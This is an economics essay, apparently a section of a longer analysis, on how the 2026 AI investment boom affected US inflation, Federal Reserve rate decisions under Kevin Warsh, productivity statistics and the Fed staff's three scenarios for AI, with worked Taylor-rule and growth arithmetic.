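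They treated video and computer equipment separately, because most of it is free of tariffs. Its prices had risen 12.2 percent in a year, whereas from 2015 to 2019 they had fallen by 6.5 percent a year. The category makes up 2.4 percent of core PCE spending, so the change adds

0.024 × (12.2 + 6.5) = 0.45 points,

in line with the 0.4 that they report. About a third of this comes from the end of the usual price falls. Computers normally get cheaper in the statistics because statisticians count a faster machine at the same price as a price cut. Before the pandemic this offset part of the inflation in other goods and services.

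| Cause | Measure of inflation | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | CPI, August | about 1 |
| AI-related demand | Core PCE, July to October | 0.4 to 0.45 |
| Tariffs | Core PCE, July | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The rows do not add up to a total because the two indexes weight goods and services differently. Housing counts for far more in core CPI, while software and computers count for more in core PCE. This helps explain why core CPI inflation was only 2.4 percent in August, when core PCE inflation had been 3.3 percent in July. The CPI alone understates AI's effect on PCE inflation, which is the measure the Fed targets.

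Another Minneapolis Fed paper, by Waugh and three other economists, gives tariffs a bigger role. It uses a model of the whole economy and finds that tariffs alone would have raised inflation by 0.7 points and reduced output by 0.7 percent (quoted in Heidelberger, 2026, *Relatively Untariffed AI Inputs Saved US Economy from Tariff Drag*). The investment boom made up for the lost output and raised prices only modestly. The two estimates of the tariff effect differ partly because a comparison across goods can miss anything that raises all prices together.

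AI was not the main cause of inflation in 2026 by any of these estimates. Without the 0.4 points from AI and the 0.2 to 0.4 points from tariffs, core PCE inflation in July would still have been 2.5 to 2.7 percent. This supports the view of officials who thought inflation had become general. Even if Goldman is right that the direct effect of AI will fade in 2027, inflation could stay above 2 percent.

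If the FOMC counts the 0.4 percentage points from AI as underlying inflation, the Taylor rule gives a policy rate 0.6 points higher, which is more than two of the Fed's usual quarter-point steps. If the committee is sure that the increase is temporary, it can leave out those 0.4 points and respond only to the extra demand. Warsh expects AI tools to improve this sort of judgement, but officials had to make it without them in the autumn of 2026.

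### The increase in September

Few investors had expected a rate increase so soon. The Federal Reserve's June minutes (2026) show that market prices then implied a single increase, in mid-2027. In the New York Fed's survey of market participants, the typical answer was no change until early 2027, followed by a cut.

In July the committee agreed that inflation was too high, but most members preferred to wait for more information. Warsh's speech at Jackson Hole a month later persuaded many that a rate rise was close. In *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) argues that Warsh had to sound tough on inflation to bring yields on long-term government bonds under control, because they had climbed after the July meeting. A simpler explanation is that inflation was too high. The two explanations are compatible, since investors who expect more inflation demand higher yields.

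On 16 September the FOMC raised the policy rate by a quarter point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. According to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026), Warsh gave three reasons: a strengthening economy, above-target inflation and geopolitical "hot spots". AI investment was a large part of the economy's strength, but Warsh did not list AI as a separate reason. He described the increase as removing "a dose of accommodation", which implied that rates had been too low to hold inflation back. Fed officials had previously called their policy modestly restrictive.

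Twelve officials expected one more quarter-point increase before the end of the year, and four expected half a point. The median projection showed no cuts in 2027.

### Bangkok and the October vote

Investors were unsure whether the next increase would come on 28 October, six days before the midterm elections. They put the chance of no change at about 55 percent on 14 October and at about 86 percent by the morning of 16 October, the day Warsh spoke in Bangkok.

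These percentages come from the prices of interest-rate futures. If the only possible outcomes are no change and a quarter-point rise, then

chance of a rise = (expected policy rate − current policy rate) / 0.25.

With the current rate at 3.875 percent, the middle of the range, a 45 percent chance of a rise implies an expected rate of 3.99 percent, and a 14 percent chance implies 3.91 percent. The large swing in the odds therefore reflects a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the expected rate.

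ABC News linked the swing to Warsh's refusal to signal a move. His remarks can explain at most part of it, because the comparison starts two days before he spoke. The September inflation figures also came out that week and should have made a rate rise more likely. His prediction about AI tools gave traders no reason to change their bets on a meeting twelve days away.

The committee voted 10 to 2 to leave the rate unchanged. Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted an increase. A governor and a regional bank president had not dissented together since 1992, according to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026). Trump has been trying to fire Cook, but the Supreme Court ruled in June that she could keep her post while the case continued.

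In its October statement, the committee called productivity growth "strong" and investment "robust" (*Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, Morningstar, 2026). It did not conclude, as Warsh had earlier, that stronger productivity made room for lower rates. It said that inflation "remains elevated" and that more information would help it decide what to do.

At his press conference, Warsh compared the September increase to medicine and said his colleagues' overwhelming judgement was that "it's starting to work some, but there's no firm conclusions". He also saw an effect on technology companies, because investors had become choosier about what they would finance. That is a large effect to attribute to a quarter-point increase after six weeks. Investors were also beginning to doubt that AI companies' revenue would keep growing so fast, which gave them a separate reason to be choosier.

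Bond traders took Warsh's answers as a hint that rates might already be high enough. The yield on two-year government bonds fell by as much as 0.11 percentage points during the day, according to Levin, and the odds of a December rate increase fell from around 95 to 83 percent.

### What the minutes added

The minutes, published on 18 November, showed more support for higher rates than the vote had. Some participants had wanted to raise the rate in October, though the reporter Nick Timiraos pointed out that they may have included presidents without a vote. *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026) emphasizes the phrase "a close call", but only "a few" of those who supported no change used it, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

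AI gave officials reasons both to raise rates and to wait. Many participants said demand from the AI buildout exceeded supply and was raising the prices of consumer technology, and several thought the pressure was spreading to other industries. Some warned that the investment surge would add to general inflation if the economy's capacity grew more slowly than they expected. Many of those who preferred to wait wanted to see whether AI investment would last and whether companies could still finance it.

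Their caution concerned debt. Most participants noted that AI companies' borrowing was growing fast, and that much of it used complicated arrangements that outsiders could not easily examine. Fed staff mentioned lease commitments that do not appear on balance sheets, and AI companies that finance one another. If AI earned less than investors hoped, these arrangements could multiply the losses. A sudden collapse in investment would reduce inflation without higher interest rates, and raising rates just before the collapse would make the slump worse.

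Most participants still expected inflation to come down as the effects of tariffs, energy prices and AI construction weakened. But ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that a "vast majority" worried it might persist. Almost all thought further rate increases would probably be necessary, and two raised the possibility of a move larger than a quarter point at the next meeting.

### November and the December meeting

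The October price figures, published on 10 November, strengthened the case for a rate increase. The 2025 government shutdown left no official 12-month CPI rate for October, but Rugaber reports that inflation accelerated and that smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. Measured prices of phones and computers normally fall as the devices improve. The record rise is good evidence of a component shortage but weaker evidence of general inflation, because phones are a small part of spending.

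Christopher Waller, a Fed governor who had voted for no change in October, made the broader case for raising rates on CNBC on 18 November. He said that core inflation had been running at an annual rate of about 3.5 percent for three months and that price increases were spreading to more goods and services. Companies had come to believe that their customers would accept price rises of about 3 percent. "That's the kind of psychology I think we need to start breaking," he said. Waller wanted a half-point increase in December and thought several more might have to follow.

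If Waller was right about companies' expectations, the chip shortage was no longer the main problem. New memory-chip factories would not stop a restaurant from raising its prices by 3 percent a year. Higher interest rates might, by leaving it with fewer customers, but they also hurt people who had no part in the AI boom. Mortgage rates were above 7 percent that autumn, and home sales had fallen sharply.

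Warsh said less than his colleagues about AI's effect on inflation. He did not mention it when he opened a conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco on 16 November, though he talked about job losses and falling share prices. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, had been blunter, saying that AI's effect on prices was clear but that its effect on productivity "remains unclear".

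By the time the minutes came out, the odds of a December increase were back at nearly 95 percent. On 4 December the mortgage banker Melissa Cohn still thought a quarter-point rise, which would take the policy rate to between 4 and 4.25 percent, was nearly certain, according to *Fed rate hike all but certain* (Once, 2026). It was less clear what Warsh would say about 2027. Trump had told reporters that week that Warsh had phoned him to say the economy was in great shape. Writing on 6 December, Brooks gave the call as one of his reasons for expecting a tough message when the meeting ended on 9 December.

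### Has Warsh boxed himself in?

The day after the October decision, Bloomberg columnist Jonathan Levin raised a different worry, that Warsh might overreact to trouble at AI companies and give up on further rate increases when inflation had been above target for almost six years. Warsh rarely says what he will do with interest rates, but he has said a great deal about AI and based much of his argument about inflation on it. An index of 50 AI companies had fallen by as much as 10 percent in October. Lenders were also demanding much higher yields from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends on borrowed money.

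Levin supported the pause in October because the stress in credit markets could have grown, but he still wanted a quarter-point rise in December. He thought a slowdown in AI spending might even help the Fed, because it would free wafers for ordinary memory chips and lower computer prices.

He says less about why an optimist about AI would overreact to a fall in AI shares. The most likely reason is that Warsh needs the investment to continue. If he believes today's data centers will lower inflation later, he may see such a fall as a threat to his whole plan, while another chairman would see a welcome cooling of demand.

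The best defense of Warsh is that a demand shock now and more supply later are perfectly compatible, and he described events in that order in Bangkok. Start from inflation of 3 percent, a neutral rate of 1 percent and no output gap, for which the Taylor rule gives 4.5 percent. During the building boom, inflation is 3.4 percent and output is 1 percent above potential:

1 + 3.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.6 percent.

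A few years later, AI has raised potential output so much that actual output is 1 percent below it, and inflation is down to 2.5 percent:

1 + 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.25 percent.

If the neutral rate has meanwhile risen to 1.5 percent, as Jefferson and Barr would expect, the result is 3.75 percent. Warsh's vote for higher rates in September 2026 is therefore compatible with his firm belief in AI.

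This defense works for what Warsh said in Bangkok but not for his advice in 2025, when he wanted rate cuts before the extra supply had arrived. It also leaves open how long the first stage will last, so high inflation in any given year can always count as part of the bumpy road. Levin's evidence that Warsh had already "blinked" is also thin, because it was mainly one day's market reaction, which had reversed within three weeks.

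Warsh will face a harder test when chip prices fall. New memory factories should make computers cheaper in 2027 and 2028, which will temporarily lower measured inflation, just as the chip shortage raised it in 2026. That drop would reflect the end of the shortage, but it could easily be mistaken for the disinflation he predicted. Evidence for his prediction has to come from higher output per hour of work at the companies that use AI.

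## November 2026: productivity so far and the Fed's scenarios for AI

US businesses produced 2.1 percent more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth is at the low end of the range for the past two years. It is faster than the 1.5 percent a year of the 2010s but well below the average of about 3 percent from 1996 to 2000, the boom Warsh compares AI to. Productivity growth began to improve before most companies used AI, and it has not sped up as AI has spread.

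### One strong quarter

The latest quarter alone looked much better. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and unit labor costs fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Economists had expected productivity growth of 2.8 percent. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), the figure gave the Fed room to cut rates.

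Since growth in unit labor costs is roughly pay growth minus productivity growth, hourly pay must have grown at a rate of about 2.9 percent. Core prices were rising faster than that in the autumn, so wages were not driving inflation. That makes inflation more likely to fade. But inflation was still well above target, and one quarter of slow growth in unit labor costs is weak evidence for cutting rates.

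An annual rate of 3.6 percent means that output per hour rose by 0.9 percent in three months. An error of a quarter of a percent in output or hours would change the published rate by a full point. Newsroom America reported in September that the second-quarter rate was 1.4 percent. The research firm Hedgeye put it at 2.1 percent in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in November, probably after a revision. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent over the whole year, so the two quarters before the second must have averaged only about 1.5 percent. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of just 0.3 percent in the third quarter, so the gain came from other industries. That would fit a technology used mainly for office work, but also many other explanations.

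In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking*, New York Fed president Williams (2026) called recognizing such changes as they happen one of the most fundamental challenges for policymakers. A rough calculation shows why. If a single year's growth typically differs from the trend by one percentage point, because of things like the timing of hiring, the average of several years is typically off by 1/√(number of years) points, or 0.58 after three years and 0.5 after four. Growth over the last three years has been about 0.9 points above that of the 2010s, which is one and a half times the typical error. The trend has probably risen, but economists can't yet be sure, and the figures don't identify the cause.

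Economists have suggested that, besides AI, the wave of new businesses since 2020 and the large number of people who moved to better-paid jobs after the pandemic may have contributed to the strong productivity growth. Warsh himself has said that the strong growth predates gains from AI adoption, according to Newsquawk's *Fed chair Warsh says if we get policy right*.

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, showed a ten-year average of productivity growth in a speech at Stanford on 12 November (*Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*, 2026). The average showed a large and lasting rise from electrification and a smaller one from the internet. She said AI enthusiasts had promised more than electrification, but "right now it doesn't look quite there." A ten-year average is slow to reflect a technology that spread after 2022, since three years of growth one percentage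 point above normal would raise it by only 0.3 points.

### What firms gain from AI

Experiments on single tasks show large gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems per hour. New workers gained about twice as much, and the most experienced hardly gained.

Gains for whole companies are much harder to find. In February 2026 Nick Bloom of Stanford and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

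The most direct attempt to measure AI's share of national productivity growth is based on a 2025 survey by Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who asked a large sample of Americans how much time generative AI saved them. Averaged over everyone, including people who never used it, the saving was 1.6 percent of working hours. The economists calculated that this could have raised productivity by up to 1.3 percent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, or about half a percentage point a year. On that estimate, AI might account for up to a quarter of recent productivity growth.

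That is probably too high, because it assumes that people correctly judge how much time they save and use it for more work, and neither is certain. In 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced programmers could use AI on. The programmers took 19 percent longer on those tasks, yet afterwards believed AI had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is no longer strong evidence about speed, but it is still a good reason to distrust surveys of time saved. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records. Workers who used AI reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but the records showed no effect on their pay or hours.

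The workers' and executives' answers could both be right. Workers who save 40 minutes a week, spread over many short tasks, may use the time for longer breaks or better-written emails, neither of which raises a company's sales.

### Why gains could come late

Reorganizing to use AI takes work that doesn't count as output. Suppose 100 employees make 100 units of a product a week. For a year, five of them stop producing and instead rewrite procedures, clean up data and train the others to use AI. The firm still pays for 100 people's hours but makes only 95 units a week, so its measured productivity falls by 5 percent. Once the new system works, everyone returns to production and output rises to 108 units a week. Measured productivity then rises by almost 14 percent, although the true gain from the original 100 units is 8 percent.

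Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. National accounts count the software a company buys or writes as investment, but not most of the training and reorganization that make it useful. While many firms are reorganizing at once, the official figures understate productivity growth, and later they overstate it. Using a measure that also allows for equipment, they estimated that uncounted investment around computers had made the level of US productivity 15.9 percent higher by 2017 than the official figures showed.

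Kristina McElheran and colleagues found a similar initial dip in productivity among American manufacturers that adopted AI before 2021, especially at older firms. The companies that got through the adjustment later grew faster than their rivals. The researchers studied earlier kinds of AI, such as software that inspects parts on a production line. Language models are easier to start using, but a firm may need just as long to reorganize its work around them.

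Warsh can therefore point to the J-curve when productivity growth is weak. But growth would also be weak if AI did little, so the theory helps only if it comes with a date by which the gains should appear. The gains from electricity and computers took decades to appear.

### Why estimates of future gains differ

The low estimate by Daron Acemoglu, which critics of Warsh often cite, comes from multiplying three numbers. AI can help with about 20 percent of the work in the economy, weighted by pay. Firms will find it worth using for 23 percent of that work within ten years. Where they use it, it will cut the cost of a task by about 14 percent:

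0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over a decade.

The first two numbers imply that AI takes on less than 5 percent of all work. Acemoglu based them on studies from 2023 and earlier, and much more capable models have appeared since. If firms used AI for 15 percent of work and saved 25 percent on it, the total would be 3.75 percent, or nearly 0.4 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into the same formula and got estimates from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

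| Estimate | Main assumption | Extra productivity growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI takes on about 5 percent of work in ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | AI spreads gradually, and its effect on growth peaks in the early 2030s | at most 0.2 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | Gains of about 30 percent on suitable tasks, with adoption as fast as for earlier technologies | 0.3 to 0.9 |
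| Aghion and Bunel | AI has the same effect as electricity or computers did | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic | Time savings estimated from users' conversations with its model Claude spread to the whole economy | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Goldman Sachs | Most firms adopt AI within about ten years | 1.5 |

Anthropic's lower figure accounts for tasks on which Claude fails. But Anthropic sells the product it is assessing, and its sample of conversations is favorable because users tend to bring a model the tasks it does well.

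Most of these estimates assume that AI does today's work more cheaply. They leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which would make all but the highest estimates look too low. Warsh emphasized this possibility in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco conference

The task force on productivity and jobs, one of five that Warsh set up in June, held its conference at the San Francisco Fed on 16 November. Warsh opened it and led three of the four discussions, and Daly led the other, according to the agenda in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026). "Our aim today is a humble one," Warsh said, "to ask the right questions" (Pringle, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, 2026).

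Warsh said that recent productivity growth had been reasonably strong but had not shifted lastingly upward, according to EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs*. In April he had told senators that America's growth potential was rising. Both statements can be true, but the November one gives the FOMC much less reason to act.

In *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, Brown (2026) reports that Max Levchin, chief executive of the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80 percent. The effect on the whole economy would be smaller. If software engineers earn about 2 percent of all wages and every company could do the same work with a fifth of them, the saving would be 1.6 percent of the national wage bill, or about 0.3 percent a year over five years.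 That gain would be worthwhile, but it would not transform the economy unless cheaper software also changed how other people work.

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, said that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier. Brown adds that startups are more willing than established firms to let AI develop products and fix faults by itself. New firms can skip the reorganization that slows old ones, so they may bring productivity gains sooner. But many startups fail in their first years, and some of Stripe's growth may come from firms that would otherwise have used a competitor.

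One dispute concerned the industries where Americans spend most of their money. Marc Andreessen, one of the task force's three leaders, predicted that AI's economic effects would disappoint both utopians and doomers. He divided the economy into fast-changing industries, such as technology and media, and slow ones, such as health care, education and housing, which "are not legally allowed to have rapid change." He said regulation would protect jobs in the slow industries, but productivity there might barely grow.

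Arithmetic supports part of his argument. Suppose that fast industries account for 20 percent of spending and raise productivity by 10 percent a year, while the rest manage 0.5 percent. National productivity growth is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 percent.

After about seven years, prices in the fast industries have halved. If people buy 30 percent more of these products, they still spend less on them, and the fast industries' share of spending falls to 14 percent. National productivity growth drops to 1.8 percent, though no industry has slowed down. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. It can occur without regulation, because a nurse's visit or a kindergarten class consists largely of a person's time.

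Erik Wexler, chief executive of the hospital group Providence, offered a counterexample, saying that AI tools that transcribe appointments were saving some of its physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. No regulation had stopped this, but the gain would not appear in the official productivity figure because Providence is a nonprofit, and the bureau excludes nonprofits from the business sector. Even at a commercial hospital, the gain would show up only if doctors used the time to see more patients or the hospital paid for fewer hours.

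In *My Warsh decoder ring*, the economist Ethan Harris had complained that Warsh had staffed the task force with "true believers", so "we already know their conclusion". Andreessen's warning that growth might stagnate does not fit that prediction well, though it does suit an investor in startups who would like fewer rules. Charles Jones, the academic among the three leaders, attended but did not speak because his employer, Anthropic, was about to sell shares to the public.

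The panel of economists, which included Bloom, thought companies would set the pace of AI adoption more than the technology would. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) describes current AI use as "wide but shallow". That matches Bloom's survey, in which most firms used AI but few noticed a difference.

The conference did not settle these questions. Much of the discussion was speculative, according to EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks*, which summarized a Reuters report. Company chiefs gave figures about their own businesses, which nobody at the event could check, and the task force has not yet published its findings. Warsh warned in October that some of the five groups might miss their year-end deadline.

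### Faster growth near full employment

Warsh also said Fed staff had begun using simplified economic models to explore how AI might affect the economy. He described three scenarios, which he called illustrations rather than forecasts, and added that the most accurate scenario was probably not among them.

In the most favorable scenario, AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average, and the country is close to full employment. Warsh thought AI might differ from electricity or the combustion engine because it could help produce ideas. Rugaber reports that Warsh said growth could stay well above its long-run average "if idea generation broadens."

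Ideas have become more expensive. Warsh cited estimates that US research effort has grown more than 20-fold since the 1930s, while the productivity of research has fallen by even more. The figures match a 2020 study by Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, who start from a simple equation:

economic growth = research productivity × research effort.

They found that effort had risen 23-fold and research productivity had fallen to 1/41 of its former level, which reduced growth to 23/41, or 56 percent, of what it had been. Research productivity declined by about 5 percent a year, so the country had to double its research effort every 14 years to keep growth steady.

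AI could supply that effort without more scientists. Suppose that half of research consists of reading, calculating and writing, which AI makes ten times faster, while laboratory work and clinical trials take as long as before. Research as a whole then becomes

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8 times as fast.

That would offset about twelve years of decline at 5 percent a year. Growth will stay high only if AI keeps improving or robots speed up laboratory work too. New drugs and materials also take time to reach the market, so most of the effect on productivity would come after the period for which the FOMC sets interest rates.

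The Fed would have the easiest job in this scenario. It could leave rates alone while costs fell, as Greenspan did in 1996, and raise them later if investment and spending grew faster than supply. Higher rates would then be a sign of success, as Jefferson had argued three days before the conference. Some historical evidence supports this view. The productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s helped push the neutral rate down, according to Williams, so a lasting acceleration should push it up. He cautions that many other things were happening in those years.

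### Widespread job loss

In another scenario, growth is still above average, but AI replaces workers instead of helping them. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes Warsh describing "substantial labor market disruption", with unemployment above the level the Fed considers full employment.

How far unemployment rises depends on how many people lose their jobs and how long they need to find new ones. If AI puts 0.1 percent of the workforce, about 170,000 Americans, out of work every month, and each of them needs a year to find another job, unemployment ends up

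0.1 × 12 = 1.2 percentage points higher.

If they find work in six months, the increase is only 0.6 points. In a growing economy, a large number of layoffs can be bearable if people find new work quickly.

Cutting interest rates can do a lot to reduce unemployment when the cause is a lack of customers. Suppose few people are moving house, so a furniture factory lays off carpenters whose skills are still useful. If the Fed cuts rates, mortgages become cheaper, families move and buy tables, and the factory calls the carpenters back.

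A translator whose agency has switched to AI is in a different position. Lower rates may bring the agency more business, but it will use AI for that work too. Lower rates may also create jobs for electricians and nurses, and it is easier to change occupation when employers are short of staff. But the translator would have to retrain, perhaps move to another city, and probably accept lower pay at first. Until enough people have changed occupation, much of the extra demand only raises wages and prices in industries short of workers.

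The Fed could still decide to accept a little more inflation. With the rough Phillips curve used earlier, holding unemployment 1.2 points below its new normal level adds only 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 points to inflation, which many people would accept in exchange for two million jobs. But prices can rise much faster once industries run out of workers or parts, as they did in 2021. If people come to expect the extra inflation, it also grows from year to year.

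Some rate cuts could be right even here, because people who lose their jobs spend less, which puts waiters and shop assistants out of work. Officials can tell the two kinds of unemployment apart by looking at job vacancies. Vacancies fall as unemployment rises when businesses lack customers, but stay high elsewhere when AI has replaced particular workers. Retraining, help with moving and income support would do more for the translator than a quarter-point cut, but only Congress and the states can pay for them.

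Economists disagree about how likely such losses are. In July, hundreds of them signed an open letter saying that institutions "must act now" to prepare for AI's economic effects, including possible mass job losses, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). One topic at the conference was a possible "China shock" for white-collar workers, a reference to the surge of Chinese imports after 2001 that closed many American factories. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment in the affected towns stayed low for more than a decade, even though jobs were plentiful nationally.

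So far the signs that AI is reducing employment are limited to a few groups. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to that of other workers since late 2022. Overall unemployment has changed little, and Warsh has noted that layoffs are low.

### A fall in share prices

In Warsh's remaining scenario, disappointed investors lower their expectations after heavy investment and large stock market gains. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more sharply than in the other two scenarios. The economy eventually recovers but never gets the productivity gains, according to Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*.

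Interest rate cuts are well suited to this kind of slump because the problem is a lack of spending. If shareholders lose 10 trillion dollars and cut their spending by 3 cents for every dollar lost, demand falls by 300 billion dollars, or about 1 percent of US output. Canceled data centers would reduce demand further. The Fed could cut rates to encourage other spending, particularly on houses, and lend to sound banks that had trouble raising money.

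Interest rate cuts would soften the slump but probably not prevent it. The Fed cut rates steeply after the technology bust of 2000, and unemployment still rose from about 4 percent to above 6 percent by mid-2003.

If Fed officials afterwards still counted on AI to raise potential output, they would overestimate how much room the economy had to recover and keep rates too low for too long, as in the 1970s.

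### Inflation, the missing variable

Warsh left inflation out of all three scenarios, as Rugaber observed for the Associated Press. The conference was about productivity and jobs, and another task force deals with inflation, so the omission may only reflect a division of labor. The staff's models may well include inflation.

Without inflation, however, the scenarios cannot tell the FOMC where to set interest rates. Take the slump, with output 2 percent below potential and a neutral rate of 1 percent. If inflation has fallen to 2 percent, the Taylor rule gives

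1 + 2 + 0 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 percent,

which would mean cutting rates by almost two points from their level in November 2026. If inflation is still 3.5 percent, it gives

1 + 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.25 percent,

which is higher than the policy rate was when Warsh spoke. The Fed would have to choose between rescuing jobs and bringing inflation down, and it would have the most freedom to cut rates if it had dealt with inflation before share prices fell.
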